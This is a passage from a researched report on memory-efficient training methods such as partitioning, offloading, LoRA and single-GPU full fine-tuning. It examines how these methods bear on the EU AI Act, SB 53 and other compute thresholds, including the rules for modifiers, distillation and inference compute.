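| GLM-4-Plus | Chinese start-up Zhipu AI | 3.6 × 10^25 | 12,000 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 150,000 |

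A start-up with enough money can therefore train a model above 10^25 FLOP. The four companies between Pythia's developers and xAI in the table still each needed as much computation as thousands of modern GPUs can do in three months.

Developers outside the largest companies have used partitioning to train models such as Tucano and Solar Open. There is less evidence for offloading in pre-training. Apart from tests on GPT-2, the evidence consists mostly of speed measurements and fine-tuning runs.

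Maurya and colleagues, most of whom work at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, see offloading as useful on shared public supercomputers because researchers who need fewer GPUs can spend less time in the queue. In their largest test, they ran a 280-billion-parameter model on 32 A100s with 40 GB each. The model states would take about 4.5 TB, more than three times the GPUs' combined memory.

But a shorter queue helps only if the job itself is short. When Maurya and colleagues trained a 40-billion-parameter model on four H100s with DeepSpeed and a local disk, each step took 242 seconds, of which 213 went to updating the parameters. A run of 100,000 such steps would take about nine months, or almost four with the 2.5-fold speed-up from their own system. For a run that long, waiting a few days for more GPUs would be well worth it.

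According to Maurya and colleagues, Meta trained the original LLaMA model, released in 2023, on 2,048 A100s for about 21 days. At the same speed per GPU, a university server with eight A100s would still need almost 15 years to do the same training.

One public programme plans to give Swiss universities 10,000 H100s. If all of them worked on one model at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month, but in practice many research groups have to share them. Matching Grok-3's training compute would take the whole cluster more than three and a half years.

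### Who has passed 10^25 FLOP

The EU may eventually have an official count of models above its threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* summary, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The article's text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission does not appear to have published it yet.

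In the best available count, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. They came from 12 developers, all of them companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed 19 of the models, and the rest came from Meta, xAI, Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu AI, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei and Aramco.

Much of this count is uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and one of those nine is for a model that Meta was still training. For many others, the developers had published too little to calculate training compute, so Epoch AI inferred it from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known training compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. The list also leaves out any model that a company or state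 trained in secret.

The number is certainly higher now. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Based on trends up to early 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Notable models are those that set records, attract many citations or matter for some other reason.

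Epoch AI also estimates how many notable models each year use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run. This number grows much more slowly in the main scenario, by 11% a year, and reaches 11 in 2030. Many more developers would then train models that only the richest companies could have trained in 2025, but few would come close to the largest models of 2030.

### Access and performance

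*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) would predict this pattern. The paper examines what happens when the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls, either because chips get cheaper or because training methods improve. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

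When costs fall, more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Everyone, including those who spend the most, also gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large company at the frontier, a smaller company and an academic group, each with a fixed budget. Suppose a new ability appears once a model reaches a certain level of performance. The large company reaches that level first. As costs fall, the smaller company reaches it too, followed later by the academic group. By then, the large company has used the same improvements to move further ahead.

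The leader's advantage shrinks if better performance stops being useful. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further improvement had little value and others could catch up. In competitive fields such as financial trading, even a small lead can remain valuable because the rewards go to whoever is ahead.

Pilz and colleagues do not apply this model to memory savings, which only partly fit it. Partitioning has both of the effects the model describes. It lets a university group train a model too large for one GPU, and it let Microsoft train Turing-NLG, which its developers described as the largest language model of its time. Larger companies also gain when the freed memory makes their GPUs more efficient.

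These gains are limited. In Epoch AI's main scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Even raising a run from 40% to 100% of its GPUs' peak rate would equal only about seven months of that growth. Cheaper chips and better training methods, by contrast, can keep lowering costs.

Offloading mainly widens access to training. Developers with plenty of GPUs have little use for it, because partitioning alone is faster for them. It helps developers with few GPUs, but only on runs short enough that memory is a tighter limit than computation.

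In Pilz and colleagues' model, spending slightly less gives slightly worse performance. However, a developer with slightly too few GPUs to hold an AI model in memory can't train it at all. Memory-efficient methods lower the minimum number of GPUs needed. They matter most to developers who have enough computing power for a job but slightly too little memory, such as a university group with a single server that wants to train a model of a few billion parameters. A frontier-scale run needs far more GPUs to finish on time than to hold the model, so lowering this minimum changes little.

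### What still decides who reaches the frontier

There is a strong case that these tools have let more people train small models. They are free and require less engineering skill than model parallelism. In the academic benchmark, training runs that had been impossible on a university server took weeks or months with the help of these tools. A research group can now study how a model of a few billion parameters learns, instead of relying on a company to publish its results.

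Memory-efficient training does not seem to have brought universities or public research programmes to the frontier. ZeRO and PyTorch's FSDP had been available for years by mid-2025, yet no university or public research programme was among the 12 developers that had trained models above 10^25 FLOP. Some would probably have done so if memory had been the main barrier. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, industry now produces over 90% of notable models, and a few organisations increasingly dominate the frontier.

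Money is the clearest reason the gap between the largest investors and others widens even when everyone has the same tools. Epoch AI finds that the hardware cost of the largest training run has roughly tripled each year. In 2025, companies were already building clusters that cost around $10 billion, and in Epoch AI's main scenario a single cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) says that AI companies are building individual data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. Pilz and colleagues assume fixed budgets to keep their model simple, but they acknowledge that the largest investors have increased their spending much faster than others.

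Electricity is another limit. Epoch AI's early projections implied unreasonably high total power use in 2030, so it reduced its assumed investment. Memory savings do little to relieve a power shortage, because a training run still needs just as many operations.

Skill and data are harder to measure. Pilz and colleagues point out that large training runs are difficult engineering projects, so buying the chips does not guarantee a good model. Leading companies may also keep improvements in hardware and training methods to themselves. According to Stanford HAI, the developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold their training code and the size of their datasets. A newcomer can download partitioning software but must work out much of the rest alone.

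People can also get a model's abilities without training it if its developer releases the parameters, however much the training cost. A university group or start-up that downloads such a model skips pre-training and needs only enough hardware to run or adapt it. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models with published parameters, such as DeepSeek R1, have been closing the gap with US frontier models released only months earlier.

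## Fine-tuning large open-weight models on small machines

The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune it, meaning train it further. Memory savings widen access most for fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter, needs the same model states as pre-training but usually far fewer operations.

Fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million English words, takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token × 10^8 tokens = 6 × 10^19 FLOP. One GPU running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s can do this much computation in about 42 hours, but the model states take 1.6 TB, enough to fill 20 GPUs with 80 GB each. The other 19 GPUs are needed only for their memory, though using all 20 would shorten the job to about two hours.

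Offloading makes the other 19 GPUs unnecessary. MegaTrain uses 12 bytes per parameter, so the model states take 1.2 TB and fit in the host memory of a single large server. At 250 trillion FLOP/s, the run takes 2.8 days.

The gap between memory and computation is even wider for a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active. Fine-tuning it on the same text takes only 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 21 hours on one GPU, but its model states take up 16 TB of memory.

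Someone who can rent GPUs gains less from offloading. The 100-billion-parameter job takes about 42 GPU-hours however many GPUs share it, so it costs about $75 at $1.80 per GPU-hour, before overhead. Offloading matters more to people who own one machine, have data they cannot send to a cloud company, or cannot get 20 well-connected GPUs at once.

### Training an adapter instead of the whole model

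Many users avoid the memory problem by leaving the original parameters unchanged. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they train a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter.

A layer's parameters might form a matrix W with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers. LoRA adds two thin matrices: B, with 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 10,000 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, and the layer computes with W + BA. Training changes only A and B, which together have 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many as W. The shared dimension, 16 here, is the adapter's rank.

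If a 100-billion-parameter model consisted entirely of such matrices, its adapters would have 320 million parameters and their model states would take about 5 GB. The original parameters must stay in memory for the forward and backward passes, at 2 bytes each, but they need no gradients or optimizer states. The total is about 205 GB, which fits on one 288 GB GPU.

LoRA also saves some computation. The backward pass still carries gradients through every layer, but it skips the multiplication that computes gradients for W. This reduces the operations per parameter per token from six to about four, so the example takes roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

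Quantised LoRA (QLoRA) stores the original parameters in 4 bits each and converts them back to 16 bits when a layer uses them. This reduces their storage from 200 GB to 50 GB, plus a few gigabytes for the scales used in the conversion. The adapters stay at higher precision because 4 bits would be too coarse for small updates. Training needs about 60 GB before activations and can fit on one 80 GB GPU.

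| Method | Memory for 100 billion parameters, without activations | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on GPUs | 1,600 GB of GPU memory | Needs about 20 GPUs with 80 GB each |
| Full fine-tuning with offloading | 1,200 GB, mostly host memory or disk | Slower, and needs a server with a lot of memory |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 205 GB of GPU memory | Limits how each matrix can change |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | About 60 GB of GPU memory | Same limit, plus rounding errors in the original parameters |

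Researchers disagree about whether adapters match full fine-tuning in quality. Liaw and Chen (2025), in *MemAscend*, write that LoRA often needs careful tuning, such as choosing the rank and the matrices to adapt. They consider full fine-tuning most important when the new material differs greatly from the pre-training data, as with private or specialised data. Yang and Wen (2026), in *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, cite earlier studies in which adapters did worse on demanding specialised tasks.

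Both papers introduce systems for full fine-tuning, so their authors have a reason to stress LoRA's weaknesses. If LoRA is sensitive to its settings, some of its poor results may also come from bad settings. Users can give an adapter more capacity by raising its rank. At rank 256, the adapters in the example would have about 5 billion parameters and their model states would take 82 GB, still a small fraction of 1.6 TB. So for many jobs, a person with one large GPU could already adapt a 100-billion-parameter model without offloading. Offloading would also let them change all of the model's parameters.

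### Full fine-tuning on one GPU

Yang and Wen's system, SlideFormer, works much like MegaTrain, with the CPU updating one layer while the GPU computes the next. They tested it on a PC with 256 GB of host memory and an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They report that this PC can fine-tune models of up to 24 billion parameters at over 95% of peak GPU performance. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model states for a model that size would fill 16 of these cards.

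The paper's timings for Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with about 14 billion parameters, show that offloading barely slows training when batches are large enough. With 32 texts in a batch, the GPU's backward pass took 340 milliseconds, while moving the gradients and updating the parameters took 220. The CPU therefore finished first, and the GPU was busy 97% of the time. With 16 texts, the backward pass took 170 milliseconds and the CPU's part took 197, so the GPU sometimes had to wait. If these are times for a single layer, as the design suggests, the whole model would train at more than 1,000 tokens per second, and the PC could get through 100 million tokens in about a day.

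SlideFormer also needs less host memory than earlier systems. It keeps gradients for only one layer at a time and makes 16-bit copies of the parameters only as needed, so it uses about 12 bytes per parameter instead of 16.

SlideFormer also saves memory at the end of the network, where the model scores every possible next token. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 possible tokens, so a batch of 32 texts with 1,024 tokens each produces over 4 billion scores. In 16-bit form these take more than 8 GB, a third of the card's memory. SlideFormer calculates them in small pieces and discards each piece after use, which reduces the memory for this layer by over 80%. Overall, Yang and Wen measured SlideFormer at 1.4 to 6.3 times the speed of the systems they compared it with.

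The SlideFormer paper also reports fine-tuning models with more than 123 billion parameters on a single RTX 4090. SlideFormer can move optimizer states and activations to disk, but it keeps the parameters in host memory because loading them from disk would slow down every layer. Stored as 32-bit numbers, 123 billion parameters take 492 GB, almost twice the test PC's host memory. Anyone repeating this would probably need as much host memory as a server has, in addition to the consumer card.

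MemAscend also addresses the host memory bottleneck. It modifies ZeRO-Infinity for fine-tuning with the model states on disk. Data moving between disk and GPU pass through host memory, and Liaw and Chen found that ZeRO-Infinity wasted much of that memory. For example, badly fitting buffers left 73% of the buffer pool unused, and a routine check for numbers that had grown too large made temporary copies of the data.

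Fixing these problems cut peak host memory by an average of 56%. On a machine with 128 GiB, this made room for texts of 131,072 tokens instead of 16,384, or batches of 32 texts instead of four. Larger batches are especially valuable here because they spread the slow disk transfers over more text. Liaw and Chen also tried an optimizer that stores its numbers in 16 bits. Combined with more direct disk access, it reduced disk traffic by 58% and raised speed by up to 57%, depending on the hardware.

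Larger models take longer but can still be fine-tuned on small machines. According to Liaw and Chen, an earlier system, LoHan, could fine-tune a 175-billion-parameter model on one RTX 4090. If the card sustained 100 trillion FLOP/s, training on 100 million tokens would take 12 days. Training Llama 3.1 405B on the same number of tokens would take a week on a GPU four times as fast. However, its model states would fill 4.9 TB even at 12 bytes per parameter, so most single servers would have to keep part of them on disk, as ZeRO-Infinity did with even larger models.

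### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

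For full fine-tuning of an ordinary model, whether the modifier crosses the threshold depends on how much text it uses. The original training and the fine-tuning each take 6 × parameters × tokens operations, and the number of parameters is the same, so the modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. LoRA takes four operations per parameter per token, so the modifier would need more than half as many tokens as the original. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly to treat large and small models alike.

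Some developers do not publish their training compute. If the modifier does not know it and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed value. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models. The first value is based on the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so it will rise if the Commission raises that threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold but that it had not committed to doing so.

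By contrast, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative. This prevents a developer from staying under the threshold by dividing one large project into stages.

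The law is less clear about an outsider who modifies a model that already exceeds 10^26. The modified model would still be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and an outsider who fine-tunes a downloaded model has used very little. The more natural reading is therefore that the outsider is not a frontier developer. Even if the outsider did count as one, a small group would have only limited duties, such as publishing basic information about the model and reporting serious incidents. Most of the law's requirements on risk assessment apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

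If the original developer trained the 100-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, training took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model above the EU threshold. The table compares the 6 × 10^19 FLOP of fine-tuning with these thresholds and with two others that never became law. One is from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes the other, which would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute.

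| Test for the modification | FLOP needed | Times the example's fine-tuning compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU, one third of original compute | 4 × 10^24 | 67,000 |
| EU fallback, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 56,000 |
| EU fallback, other general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10^22 | 560 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, 15% of original compute | 1.8 × 10^24 | 30,000 |
| SB 1047, vetoed | 3 × 10^25 | 500,000 |
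| SB 53, counting only the modifier's own compute | 10^26 | 1.7 million |

A single GPU would need over 300 years to reach the EU's one-third threshold for this model. Even with the original training compute added, the example stays below SB 53's threshold, at about an eighth of 10^26 operations. A modest cluster could reach only the lowest fallback value. Fifty GPUs could pass it in under three weeks, but that run would be far larger than ordinary fine-tuning.

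The European Commission intended this result. It explains in its *General FAQ* that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", so that most developers can build on existing models without the full regulatory burden. It acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may meet the test today and calls the test primarily forward-looking.

### Small changes with large effects

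The objection to these tests is that compute measures the amount of training, while regulators care about how the training changed the model. A short run on well-chosen data can make a strong model much better at a particular task. Fine-tuning can also weaken the original developer's safeguards. The fine-tuned model inherits abilities that took 10^25 FLOP to create, but the legal test for the modifier counts only the 6 × 10^19 FLOP used for fine-tuning.

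Pistillo and Villalobos give some evidence for the first part of this argument. They compare test scores before and after fine-tuning for three families of models, one of them trained further on mathematics. Fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute in every case, yet it could affect scores considerably, especially on narrow tasks. Their 15% rule would therefore have excluded all these cases. They chose 15% because general performance improves by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, when fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute.

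The best defence of a high threshold is in the same paper, where Pistillo and Villalobos describe it as generally accepted that fine-tuning mostly adjusts a model's existing general capabilities and adds little to them. If so, a threshold for modifiers can reasonably ignore small runs when the concern is general capability. It is a poor guide to specific dangerous skills or a loss of safeguards, because fine-tuning can cause either with little compute.

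This problem exists even without offloading, because an adapter run on a single GPU, or two hours of training on rented GPUs, also falls far below every threshold in the table. Offloading adds to the problem by letting people change all of a model's parameters on a machine they own, without a cloud company that might notice misuse.

One reply is that the law already covers the original developer. The Commission treats a model as having systemic risk throughout its life, and its provider must keep assessing and reducing that risk even after releasing the parameters under an open-source licence. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider stays responsible for smaller modifications, unless someone else markets the modified model under their own name. The Commission's reasoning supports this inference. It holds modifiers responsible above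 the one-third threshold partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee what such large changes will do, which implies that providers should anticipate smaller ones. SB 53's definition of deployment similarly includes making a model available for modification.

This reply works best before release. A developer can fine-tune its own model to see how easily the safeguards fail, then strengthen them or keep the parameters private. After release, the developer cannot recall the copies or control what people do with them. The reply also fails for a model whose original developer has no systemic-risk duties, either because the model is below 10^25 FLOP and the Commission has not designated it, or because the developer never put it on the EU market.

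Another reply is that ordinary law already applies to people who modify models. Fraud and unauthorised access to computers are crimes whether or not the offender used a fine-tuned model. In the EU, anyone who builds a modified model into a product may also have duties under the AI Act's rules for AI systems, which, for example, prohibit certain manipulative uses. These rules do not depend on training compute, so they can apply to someone who fine-tuned a model on a single GPU over a weekend.

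But criminal law usually operates after the harm, and investigators have to find the offender first. It is also harder to apply to someone who publishes a modified model that strangers then misuse. Compute thresholds are meant to give regulators information earlier, and ordinary law does not replace that. The EU's duties for model providers also would not apply to a person who modifies a model and keeps it for private use, however much compute they used, because only someone who places a model on the market counts as a provider.

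Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because a line low enough to include the example would also include almost anyone who fine-tunes a large model for a couple of days, most of them for harmless purposes. The Commission's broader standard is more promising because it refers to a significant change in systemic risk, and compute is only an indication of that. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's guide, calls this standard the core test and the one-third figure a rule of thumb. The guidelines are also not legally binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could find that a small modification had made someone a provider. For now, the Commission has told modifiers to expect to become providers only above one third.

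## Whether thresholds on training compute remain valid

Fine-tuning a large model takes so little compute that it falls below almost every legal threshold, with or without offloading. But legislators chose 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP with the training of large new models in mind. Whether memory savings undermine the thresholds for such training depends on what counts toward each law's threshold and what happens when a developer exceeds it.

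### What the laws count and require

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission then if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

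A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, for example with actual or forecast test scores. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards justify an exemption, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

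On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. All of these developers have basic duties under the law. Those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

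New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, covered models whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law and added that law's $500 million revenue test.

US Executive Order 14110 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Companies training models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety tests, but the order did not restrict training.

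| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to assess and reduce it | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, plus a risk framework for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties, mainly for developers with revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
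| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |

### Pressure to change the EU figure

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which the AI Act lets it adopt itself. It has been under pressure to do so for more than a year. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

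The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. In July the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold by the end of November 2026.

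### The argument against the thresholds

People who call a compute threshold "invalid" can mean at least four things: that the number does not measure the computation a developer performed, that computation is a poor guide to what a model can do, that the threshold covers the wrong developers, or that no one can check the number. A threshold can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others.

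The argument from memory-efficient training runs roughly as follows:

1. Memory-efficient methods let a developer train a given model on less hardware.
2. More developers can therefore train the kind of model that legislators were worried about.
3. These developers can stay below the thresholds.
4. The thresholds therefore no longer cover the models they were written for.

The first premise is true of the hardware needed to fit a model in memory, but mostly false of the hardware needed to finish training a large one. The second premise is therefore true for models of a few billion parameters, but not for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which still needs about 3,200 modern GPUs for 90 days.

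The third premise is the weakest. A developer who moves the optimizer states to disk still performs about six operations per parameter for every token, so total compute doesn't change. Running the optimizer on the CPU doesn't change it either, since the update is a tiny part of the arithmetic. Smaller number formats don't lower the count, because the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Offloading can even raise the total, because it works best with large batches, and a model may learn less from each token when batches are very large.

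The conclusion would not follow even if the second premise were true. Suppose a university somehow trained a model with 10^25 operations on a single server. Those operations would still count toward the threshold, and the law would cover the model if the university put it on the EU market. The university could object that legislators never meant to burden a group of its size. That would be a reason to change who has to comply, but it would not show that the threshold had missed a dangerous model.

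### Recomputed activations

Activation checkpointing is an exception, because it saves memory by doing extra arithmetic. With full recomputation, training takes about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Consider a model whose training takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. The GPUs actually perform:

8 × 10^24 × 8/6 ≈ 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP

The model exceeds the EU threshold only if the repeated forward pass counts. The same is true of any run that recomputes all activations and uses between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula. Many developers recompute only some activations, which narrows the range.

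The European Commission's guidelines let providers leave out recomputation done to save memory, so this model stays below the threshold. This is the right result if compute is meant to indicate capability, because recomputation produces the same activations a second time and doesn't improve the model. If it counted, two developers could train identical models and only the one with less memory would face the extra duties.

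However, a developer who estimates compute from GPU-hours has to use a utilisation figure that excludes recomputation. If GPUs use 53% of their peak capacity for arithmetic, and a quarter of that arithmetic is recomputation, only about 40% of peak capacity goes to operations that count towards the threshold. Using 53% would give an estimate of 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 8 × 10^24.

SB 53 does not mention recomputation, but a literal count of operations would include it. A Californian developer whose run uses between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, not counting recomputation, would therefore be wise to ask a lawyer whether the run exceeds the law's 10^26 threshold. This question is likely to affect few runs.

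The effect is also no larger than the ordinary uncertainty in these estimates. The Commission accepts figures that are accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true total was 1.04 × 10^25. The estimates are accurate enough to separate a model at 10^24 from one at 10^25, but they can't reliably show that a model at 9 × 10^24 is below the 10^25 threshold.

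### Better training methods

The link between compute and capability has weakened for reasons that have little to do with memory. The most important is algorithmic progress. Better model design, data and training methods let developers reach the same performance with fewer operations.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They used more than 200 test results published between 2012 and 2023.

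EU legislators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in late 2023. If the trend has continued, a developer in late 2026 could match a 10^25 FLOP model from that time with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, with estimates ranging from 7 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24. These numbers are rough because the study measured how well models predict text, not whether they can do anything dangerous. But even at the slowest estimated rate, the compute needed to match a model at the threshold falls by a factor of about six in three years. Counting recomputation changes a training run's total by a third at most, which is equivalent to about three months of progress at the central rate.

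Whether the 10^25 threshold is becoming too high or too low depends on which models regulators want it to cover. If they want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, it is becoming too high, because developers can reach that level with less compute each year. It is becoming too low to single out the most advanced models, since the leading developers keep using more compute and a growing number of less advanced models also exceed it.

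The EU law is closer to the second aim. The European Commission explains that "high-impact capabilities" do not refer to a fixed level and that the bar should rise as models improve. France and Germany's demand for a higher threshold fits this definition, whatever their motives. Critics who worry that small models are becoming dangerous disagree with the definition as well as the threshold.

### Mixture-of-experts models

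Memory savings indirectly affect the link between compute and capability. Mixture-of-experts models tend to perform better than ordinary models trained with the same number of operations, but they need a lot of memory for the computation they use. Saving memory therefore makes them more practical.

The difference can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. An ordinary trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold in the table. A trillion-parameter model with 50 billion active parameters takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP on the same text, which is below every threshold except the old one for biological models. It probably won't be as capable as the ordinary model, but it will be much more capable than a 50-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute.

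The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. According to its technical report, the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives a training compute of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek used ZeRO's first stage to train the model.

This is probably the best case for the claim that memory-efficient training undermines compute thresholds, but it is still weak. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 GPUs with 80 GB each, or about 164 TB of memory in total, while the model states would take under 11 TB at 16 bytes per parameter. DeepSeek still needed some way to divide the model among its GPUs, but the low operation count came from the model's design.

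### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model can gain abilities that would have taken much more compute to develop from ordinary text. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with its reasoning model, R1. It reported that one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

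The European Commission requires providers to count the forward passes that generated the student model's training data, including data they later discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. Providers do not have to count the compute used to train the teacher model.

Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens of text and trains an 8-billion-parameter student on them. Generating the text takes 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, at about two operations per parameter per token, and training the student takes another 4.8 × 10^22. The total is about 8.6 × 10^23, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. If someone else had already published the text, the developer would count only the 4.8 × 10^22. Neither count includes the roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B, on which the student depends.

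If the teacher's compute counted too, anyone who distilled a large model into a tiny one for a phone would have the full 4 × 10^25 FLOP counted toward the threshold and become a provider of a model with systemic risk, however limited the result. As a compromise, the first version of the RAISE Act in New York's legislature covered a model distilled from a frontier model only if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. That would have excluded most hobbyists and researchers, but also the example above, which would cost well under $1 million.

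### Computation after training

A developer can also improve a model's answers by having it do more computation when people use it. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and pick the best one. A 100-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to write 100,000. None of this adds to its training compute, so it doesn't affect whether the model exceeds the threshold.

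Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) examined several such techniques in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* and found that a developer could often cut training compute by about a factor of ten by using ten or more times as much compute on each answer. If that holds, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could sometimes perform like one trained with 10^25, at least for users willing to pay for the extra compute. The gain depends heavily on the task and is largest where the right answer is easy to recognise, as with a computer program that can be tested.

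Models usually learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the developer rewards the successful ones. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so this training counts toward the total. Only the compute later used to answer users is excluded.

### The defence that compute is only a first filter

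Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at the company Cohere, drew on several of these trends in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that the thresholds governments had designed would probably fail to reduce risk. One of her main reasons was that small recent models often outperform much larger older ones. For example, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which came out less than a year earlier.

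Comparing the two models by size exaggerates how poorly compute predicts performance. Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters, but Meta trained its smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual formula, Falcon therefore took about five times as much compute. That difference still supports Hooker's point, since it could put the weaker model above a threshold and the stronger one below.

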